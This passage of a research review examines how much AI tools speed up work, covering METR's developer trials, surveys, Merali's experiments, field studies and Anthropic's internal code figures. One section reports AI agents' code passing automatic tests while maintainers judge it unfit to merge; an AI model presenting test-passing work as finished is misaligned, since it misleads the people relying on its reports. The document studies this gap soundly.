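METR's trial had only 16 developers, but it randomized tasks rather than people, so the comparison rests on 246 tasks. The confidence interval for the slowdown hardly changed when METR allowed for similarities between one developer's tasks, and it widened somewhat when METR resampled the developers as well. Since the standard interval starts at only +2%, a wider one could include no slowdown. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the 38% saving that experts predicted than for a slowdown of exactly 19%. With so few developers, it is also risky to apply the result to programmers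 in general.

Another objection is that the participants had not learned to use the tools well. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. METR gave them training, and developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made no clear difference either.

The evidence on long practice is much thinner, because it comes from only two developers, too few to settle the question. The only developer initially recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI, which critics could take as proof that the others lacked skill with the tool. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks moves the estimated speedup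 for experienced users to about zero.

METR largely accepts the objection about familiar code. It says the trial is compatible with substantial speed-ups in new projects or unfamiliar code, and earlier experiments with set programming exercises found such speed-ups. Most programmers don't have five years' experience of the code they are changing, which limits how widely the result applies but doesn't make it wrong for people who know their code well.

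METR also checked the times that developers reported against recordings of their work. Where it had usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on their length and 24% based on reported times. Developers who completed all their tasks still slowed down by 21%, so unfinished tasks don't explain the result. AI may have encouraged developers to do more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though this difference could easily be chance. If extra work had caused the slowdown, developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks should have slowed down most, but they slowed down less than the rest.

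### Code that passes tests but needs more work

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, has a time horizon of about an hour. An agent running it should complete many of the trial's tasks without help, so it is odd that developers with access to it got slower. In a follow-up experiment, METR (2025) gave an agent with this model 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the original developers had written tests for each one, which the agent could not see.

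The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. That is roughly what its time horizon would predict, so the tasks were not unusually hard. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged none ready to merge into the project. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault. The four that passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, and 42 minutes to fix an average attempt.

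These faults only partly explain the slowdown. Fixing an attempt in 42 minutes saves 36 minutes compared with spending 78 minutes (1.3 hours) on the whole task. Prompting, waiting, reading and abandoned attempts would have to take up those 36 minutes to cancel the saving. METR may also have underestimated repair times, because its staff could see the finished human solution. The trial's participants did not usually delegate a whole task, and they used Cursor's agent on only 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed.

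In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a larger test using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 problems, written by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

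Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automatic tests, a gap nine times its standard error. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a rejected change. METR thinks that better prompting might fix many of the faults, so the gap does not necessarily show a limit on what the models can do.

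When comparing growth rates, the size of the gap between automatic scores and scores under human review matters less than whether it is widening. Scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that set a record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap's size is well established, but these estimates don't establish that it is growing. If the gap is stable, benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are at any given time but still give a fair idea of how fast they improve.

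Newer models have not eliminated the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Faulty code can also take up other people's time. METR's first trial counted the hours of the developer who wrote the code but not the hours of the colleague who reviewed it. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI, in which individual output rose but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster. A trial that times only the developer who wrote the code could miss much of this extra work.

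### The follow-up trial

METR began its second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The group submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in a post titled *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

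| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Neither of the later estimates rules out zero effect, but the change between the trials is more informative. Uplift for the returning developers in the later trial was 1.45 times as high as for the whole group in the first. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.05 to 2.0, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. However, the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who didn't, and METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up grew.

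In the second trial, the new recruits seem to have gained less from AI than the returning developers. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the first trial if AI helps least with large, mature projects. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, and the two groups may also have been selective in different ways.

METR found several problems with the data. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial missed many of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

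| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refuse to take part | Too low |
| Participants withhold tasks that AI would speed up | Too low |
| Lower pay makes both kinds of avoidance more common | Too low |
| Participants leave tasks unfinished when they cannot use AI | Probably too low |
| Participants do other work while agents run | Uncertain, but too low if they count the waiting time |
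| The finished work differs in quality with and without AI | Uncertain |

Unfinished tasks probably bias the estimate because people are likely to give up on slow, tedious ones, which leaves quicker tasks in the group without AI. In the most extreme case, one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to that group.

It is hard to define how long a task takes when developers do other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its code, and does something else for the 40 minutes in between. Reporting an hour for the task would make AI look three times as slow as it was. Reporting 20 minutes could make it look slightly too fast, because that may leave out the effort of switching between tasks.

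METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the others, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the biggest gainers, which raised the overall speed-up to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

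No reanalysis can recover the missing tasks, however, and they may be unlike any that developers submitted. If the submitted tasks took 6% less time with AI, and developers withheld a quarter of their work (measured in hours without AI) on which AI would halve the time, the true saving would be

0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 50% = 17%

That is an uplift of 1.20. If all the withheld work were like the task that takes two hours instead of 20, the saving would be 27% and the uplift 1.37. The range is wide because nobody recorded how much work the developers withheld. Under these assumptions, though, uplift stays well below 2 even if the bias is large.

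Benchmark results improved much more than the returning developers' measured uplift over the same months. Time horizons were about twice as long for GPT-5 as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five times as long for Opus 4.5, while uplift grew by a factor of 1.45. The gain from AI (uplift minus 1) went from −0.16 to +0.22, and because it changed sign, it has no doubling time to compare with that of time horizons. The trials support the direction of the benchmark trend but cannot confirm its rate.

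METR has considered paying more, running shorter and more intensive trials, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but would probably make even more of them refuse to join. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone an AI model. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a model-training program, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either one speeds up work compared with using no AI.

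### What workers say about speed and value

Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because respondents only have to imagine it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. They reported a median speed uplift of 3x. METR also asked three questions about value, such as how many months the respondent would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. The median uplift in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question.

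Speed and value differ mainly because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on data analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 32 hours, and the researcher spends the other eight building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 48 hours without AI. The dashboard is only as useful as 12 hours of the old analysis, so it was not worth building before.

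| What the researcher compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks only | 40 / 32 | 1.25 |
| Time for everything now done | (40 + 48) / 40 | 2.2 |
| Value of the week's work | (40 + 12) / 40 | 1.3 |

The researcher could truthfully report a speed uplift of 2.2, although an employer would get only 30% more value. METR suspects many people answer productivity questions this way. The bias can also go in the other direction if AI lets the worker do an especially valuable task that they could not have done at all without it. Value is closer to what matters for the economy, but it is harder to judge, and the survey left respondents to decide what they, their team or their managers would find valuable.

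There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Participants in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just finished the work. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier finding. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

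Most answers were at least fairly consistent, and METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for contradictions and other signs of poor quality. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that people believe in the gains they report. But those beliefs could still be wrong, and METR treats the salary figure as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries.

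Changes in these estimates over time may be more reliable than their levels. Asked the same question about each date, the median respondent put value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. Taken literally, the gain from AI rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months, compared with 4.3 months for time horizons. The forecast implies much slower growth, with the gain taking about 20 months to double.

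In the first trial, developers estimated their uplift at 1.25 when it was measured at 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents did the same at both dates, their true uplift would have risen from about 0.87 to 1.33. The seven-month doubling time would then be meaningless, because the gain would have started below zero, but the ratio between the two years would still be about 1.5. That is close to the 1.45 that METR measured between its trials, though the agreement may be a coincidence, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed. If exaggeration grew with the enthusiasm for coding agents in early 2026, the true increase was smaller.

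## Randomized trials in other jobs and with successive models

Most productivity trials compare workers who have one AI tool with workers who have none. They measure the tool's effect at one moment, so they cannot show how fast the effect grows as models improve. Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali can show this because they randomly assigned each worker one of 13 models.

### Translators with weaker and stronger models

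For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators who work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, as a test of skill, and then five more with one of the models. A small control group translated the five without AI. A text took about ten minutes. The translators earned $10 plus a $2 bonus for every translation that three experts graded at least 6 out of 7.

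Access to a model cut the average translation time from 10 minutes to 6.9, an uplift of 1.45. Among translators with AI, each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model cut the time by another 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. The half of translators who had been slower on the text they translated without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9%.

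The 12.3% is a saving of 51 seconds divided by the average time. Merali also fitted the logarithm of time, which gives very slow translations less weight, and found a saving of about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 15%. The models' training computation spanned only a little more than a hundredfold range, which is too narrow to justify extending the line very far.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

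The second experiment, which Merali (2025) published under the same main title, had more than 500 participants in consulting, data analysis and management. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included interpreting a statistical test and correcting a junior analyst's report. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 if an experienced colleague in the field graded it at least 5 out of 7.

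Each year of model progress cut the time by 8%, with a confidence interval from about 0.5% to 15%. A tenfold increase in training computation cut it by 6%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to more computation and the rest to better algorithms. The split comes from subtracting one uncertain estimate from another, so it could easily be wrong.

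| Workers and tasks | Less time per tenfold computation | Less time per year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | 12.3% | about 10% |
| Consultants, analysts and managers | 6% (not significant) | 8% |
| Their analytical tasks only | 5% (not significant) | 10.7% |
| Their tasks that needed tools | 7% (not significant) | 4.8% (not significant) |

The yearly figure for translators is converted from the effect of a tenfold increase in training computation. The conversion assumes that training computation grows about sixfold a year, the rate in Merali's second experiment, so a tenfold increase takes about 15 months.

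Progress seems to have been slower on tasks that needed tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, than on analytical tasks. However, the difference in yearly rates almost disappears (10.5% against 9.6%) when Merali adjusts for participants' backgrounds. There is better evidence that models helped less on tasks with tools overall. Having any model raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks with tools. Participants had a plain chat window, so none of the models could open the spreadsheet or send the email, and the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

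Even the 8% may be too high an estimate of progress between models, because the yearly regression includes people who worked without AI and dates their "model" to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the slope therefore reflects the effect of having AI. The same method makes the quality of analytical work appear to rise by almost 0.4 points a year, but among people who had AI, quality did not rise with the model's training computation.

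Merali's headline figure is an 81% rise in base earnings per minute with AI compared with no AI, but it divides the gain by the regression's constant. The simple group averages were $0.98 a minute without AI and $1.47 with it, a rise of 50%. Average time fell much less, from 26.7 minutes to 25.0, and that difference could be chance. Both results can hold because very fast workers have a large effect on average earnings per minute. Someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute, compared with 30 cents for someone who takes 50 minutes.

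### Why the yearly gain is so small

If task time falls by 8% a year, speed uplift grows by about 8.7% a year and doubles in a little over eight years. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days. Part of this gap exists because time horizons track increasingly long tasks, while Merali used the same short tasks for every model.

The time spent briefing the model and checking its work limits the saving, as in the earlier example of a programmer with an agent. If briefing and checking take 10 minutes on a task that takes 26 minutes without AI, a model with a 26-minute time horizon reduces the expected time to 23 minutes. After four doublings of the time horizon, the expected time is 11.5 minutes, and after eight it is 10.1.

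Something besides this limit must also have held Merali's participants back. In the example, the first four doublings halve the time, and they would take less than a year and a half at METR's rate. The participants gained far less than that, although most of the models in the experiment came from years when time horizons were approaching or passing 26 minutes. The comparison is rough because METR's figures are for agents doing software tasks.

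The grades suggest that the participants themselves partly limited how much they gained from better models. Merali had the models do the analytical tasks alone and found that their average grade rose by half a point with each tenfold increase in training computation. The best scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. But people working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weakest models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

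Merali interprets this as people pulling the work towards their own level. Participants may also have had too little reason to do better, since any grade from 5 to 7 paid the same. Pasting in the best model's answer would have been quick and would usually have earned the bonus, so they either didn't recognise how good it was or didn't ask for a complete answer. They rated their own use of the model at only 3.6 out of 5. An employer of these workers would have received somewhat faster work of the same quality, even though a benchmark would have shown the models' full progress.

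### The earlier field experiments

In the best-known study of AI in a real workplace, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an assistant based on a GPT model. Agents solved about 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. This was not a randomized trial, but the company gave agents the assistant at different times, which provided a comparison group. Novices improved by about a third and the most experienced agents hardly at all. As AI Native Landscape notes, agents who had the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents who had no assistant and more than six months of experience.

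*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The trials tested an early form of GitHub Copilot, which suggested completions for the line or block of code a programmer was typing. Among 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it.

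*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on the company's product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without GPT-4. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it.

These results are fairly typical. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) combined more than a thousand estimates from 41 studies and found an average gain of 17%. Researchers publish striking results more readily, and the paper used two methods to correct for this publication bias. One lowers the average to 7%, while the other leaves it unchanged. Of the 26 papers that reported who benefited most, 16 found that workers with less skill or experience did.

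That pattern has persisted with newer tools. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business task. AI helped everyone, and people with less education most, but the gap between the groups remained in a later exercise without AI. A firm with mostly experienced staff can therefore expect a below-average gain, at least from assistants of this kind.

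### Trials with newer models and agents

There are still very few trials of agents outside programming, but *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes an experiment that tested a reasoning model in law. OpenAI's o1-preview and a legal research tool, Vincent AI, both improved the quality of most kinds of legal work and substantially raised productivity. o1-preview was the first reasoning model, so even this trial predates most of the recent rise in benchmark scores.

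In January 2026 Anthropic published a trial with a much less favourable result. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short exercises with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant, which was able to write the full solution. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner (InfoQ, 2026), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a quiz afterwards they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who worked unaided.

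The trial may slightly understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time at 35 minutes, while everyone with AI finished. Recordings show that some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, which offset potential time savings. The four who handed the whole task to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% in the quiz. Four others, who repeatedly asked the AI to find their mistakes, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. The quiz result is stronger evidence, and it points to a drawback that task times don't measure, since a programmer who has not learned the library will be slower at correcting AI-written code later.

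Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping their control group from using AI, which is a problem for any trial of this kind. In their first pilot, 35% of the group used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite clearer warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Such cheating makes AI look less useful than it is. If AI cuts task time by 30% and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the measured saving is only 24%. METR had a related problem with developers who refused to give up AI at all.

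A study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. PPC Land reports that the agents were much faster but did worse work, and that automating tasks could slow people down by 17.7% once they had checked the results. The study didn't randomly assign workers to work with or without agents, and it came out in November 2025, just as better coding agents were arriving.

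### Does uplift rise with the date of the model?

Merali's experiments are the clearest evidence that productivity gains grow as models improve, though the growth was slow. The experiments kept the tasks the same and assigned the models at random. Studies of programmers, which follow different people over several years, have produced two conflicting results.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, and it changed little as they added newer studies, even though models improved rapidly. They suggest that the gain may not depend mainly on the model's capability.

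The data are not enough to support that conclusion. A running average responds slowly to change. If eight studies find an effect of 0.2 and two new ones find 0.6, the average rises only to 0.28. The effect also varies widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratories to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, so a shift from small laboratory exercises to real projects could hide a considerable improvement in the tools. A study's date is also a poor guide to its model's date, as six of the 14 studies tested Copilot and only two tested Cursor.

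*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used a single method to compare generations of coding tools. The study tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted a tool, and matched each with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. In 2022, autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. By 2025, developers who had also adopted coding agents, including ones that work unsupervised, made about 180% more commits than they would have without any of these tools.

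The most useful part of the study follows people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gain in commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 was released. Early Copilot users in 2022 showed no such rise, and Copilot's underlying model did not change in those months. Practice alone would have produced a more gradual increase in both groups. This is good evidence that a better model raises the same people's output, although the Claude Code users chose the tool themselves, may have changed what they worked on, and got better agent software at about the same time.

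The size of the increase depends on what one counts. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by about 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all the tools together. From 2022 to 2025, the gain in commits therefore doubled about every 17 months and the gain in releases about every 23 months. Both gains grew much faster than anything in Merali's data, but several times more slowly than the time horizons. Demirer, Musolff and Yang think that later human work, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, limits the final output.

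Uplift can grow much faster on tasks with more room for improvement. In METR's pilot with a fixed research task, people worked 1.8 times as fast with a model about four months newer. They had agents, eight hours, and a program they could always make a little faster, none of which applies to a 26-minute report written in a chat window. The growth rate of uplift thus depends on the task at least as much as on the models, and a single figure for the whole economy would have to average over both kinds of jobs.

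### How old the tested models are

Companies take months to agree to and run a trial, and researchers take longer to analyse and publish the results. The support company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study introduced its assistant in 2020 and 2021. The working paper came out in April 2023, and a journal published it in February 2025. The Procter & Gamble trial ran from May to July 2024, according to AI Native Landscape, and the working paper followed in 2025. Shen and Tamkin published their trial's results in January 2026, but its assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

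A delay of k months is k/4.3 doublings of the time horizon at the rate since 2023.

| Age of the model at publication | Doublings missed | Growth in time horizon since |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| 20 months (Shen and Tamkin) | 4.6 | 25-fold |
| 24 months | 5.6 | 48-fold |

A newly published trial may therefore be three to five doublings out of date as evidence about current models. How much this matters depends on how much each doubling raises uplift. At Merali's 8% a year, uplift would grow by only about 15% in 20 months. An uplift of 1.3 in a trial would then be 1.5 with a current model, which is still a large increase in the gain, from 30% to 50%.

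In 2024, Merali estimated what two older studies would have found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that other jobs benefit from stronger models in the same proportion as translation. The gain would have been about 25% in customer support instead of the working paper's 14%, and 55% in an experiment on professional writing instead of 40%. If this is right, national forecasts that rely on the original figures are too low. But the assumption is a strong one, since support agents who spend most of a call listening to a customer may have much less to gain than translators.

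Publication delay explains why published uplifts are lower than current ones, but not why uplift grew so slowly in Merali's data, which came from testing old and new models in the same experiment. The delay matters more when the type of tool changes, because results for a chat assistant cannot be scaled up to predict the uplift from an agent that works alone for hours.

Researchers have registered several trials that should help. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, planned for February 2026, compares agents that employees build for their own work with a centrally developed agent and with Microsoft's standard Copilot. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, which began in July 2026 and runs until July 2027, a large consulting firm rewards a randomly chosen half of its employees for training agents on their own knowledge. If the results take another year to appear, the agents from the trial's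 first weeks will be two years old, or between five and six doublings behind. The firm will probably also upgrade the underlying models during the trial, which would make the result an average over several generations of AI.

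## AI's effect on AI development at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers use its newest models, often before customers can, so data from inside the company avoid much of the delay that makes published trials out of date. The data also cover several stages of the same work, from the code that engineers write to the speed at which new models improve, and the measured effect of AI is much smaller at the last stage than at the first.

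### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 but had begun to climb in 2025, so the choice of baseline matters only if it includes 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

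Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the new code does jobs nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so they raise speed uplift more than value uplift.

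Employees' own estimates are lower than eightfold. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a literal fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

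METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported that AI increased the speed of their work much more than its value.

### From code to research output

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, tried to calculate how much more research an eightfold rise in code implies. Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. The simplest version uses a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas function:

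research output = code^f × other work^(1 − f)

Here f is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and other work stays the same, then

uplift = M^f

Kwa sets the exponent f at 50%, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. Each doubling of code then raises research output by 41%, so an eightfold increase in code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

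This version makes a particular assumption about how far code can stand in for other work. The two might instead be complements, like left and right shoes, so that extra code is worth little without more ideas and experiments to go with it. Or they might be close substitutes, so that researchers can get much the same result by coding more and thinking less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written here as θ, which is near zero for strict complements and high for close substitutes. The more general formula is

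uplift = [f × s^(θ − 1) + 1 − f]^(1/(θ − 1))

where s is how many times faster AI makes coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows s, but a researcher who divides the week as productively as possible will produce M = s^θ / uplift^(θ − 1) times as much code. Since M is known to be about eight, each value of θ implies a value of s.

| Elasticity of substitution (θ) | Coding speed-up implied | Time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
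|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Suppose a researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week now produces eight times as much code. If code and other work are complements, the researcher has good reason to cut coding to about 7 hours and spend the rest of the week on other work, which is now the bottleneck. Producing that much code in 7 hours requires an enormous speed-up, and the freed time raises other work by two-thirds. If the two are substitutes, the researcher codes for 33 hours, so a much smaller speed-up is enough, but other work falls by two-thirds. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases because extra code is worth less in the case with the larger speed-up.

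The offset is this exact only because the figure happens to be eight. For values of θ near 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

f(1 − f) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (θ − 1)

The bracketed term is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. With a fourfold or fifteenfold rise in code, the choice of θ would matter more.

When θ is zero, the general formula reduces to the earlier one for how much unaided tasks limit a programmer's uplift. If half the job is unaided, uplift cannot exceed 2, and code output cannot more than double. An eightfold rise in code is therefore incompatible with strict complements, unless much of the code is padding or of little use.

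The share of time spent coding affects the uplift far more than θ does. At 30%, the share in the earlier example of a programmer's week, the same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the 50% figure but does not vary it.

### Discounts for longer and less useful code

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be serious. Kwa therefore gives high-stakes code a much smaller speed-up than low-stakes code, for example 2.8-fold compared with 22.6-fold. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

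AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift to around 2. But Kwa doubts that length explains much of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and later models do not seem much wordier.

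Other code works but contributes little. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, including a web page for watching long agent runs and a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. If half of Anthropic's new code is worth only a tenth as much as ordinary code, the useful amount rises 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. If the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to about 1.5. Kwa thinks discounts this large are unlikely and gives 2.5 as a central estimate. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the undiscounted uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

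When researchers become faster, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast.

| Assumption about the new code | Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
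|---|---|---|
| As useful as the old code | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI speeds up routine code more | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

An eightfold increase in code corresponds to about a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output and about a 1.7-fold increase in the speed of research.

Kwa warns that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The result is an estimate of potential speed and uses no observed research results. It assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research, although they may write more code because AI has made coding fun. A commenter on a cross-post of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

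Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of GitHub developers found that with all the AI tools together, developers made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases. As a rough estimate, if the same relationship between code and finished work held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean about 1.7 times as much finished work. That is well below Kwa's central estimate for researchers, though a release is a poor stand-in for a research result.

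Kwa's formula, applied to the three quarterly figures for code, gives researcher uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. The gain from AI (uplift minus 1) therefore roughly tripled in two quarters, doubling about every three and a half months. That is as fast as time horizons have grown and far faster than the gains grew in Merali's experiments. If padding or low-value code also grew over those months, the true rate was slower.

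### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could examine results instead of inputs. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and their combined hours equalled those of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

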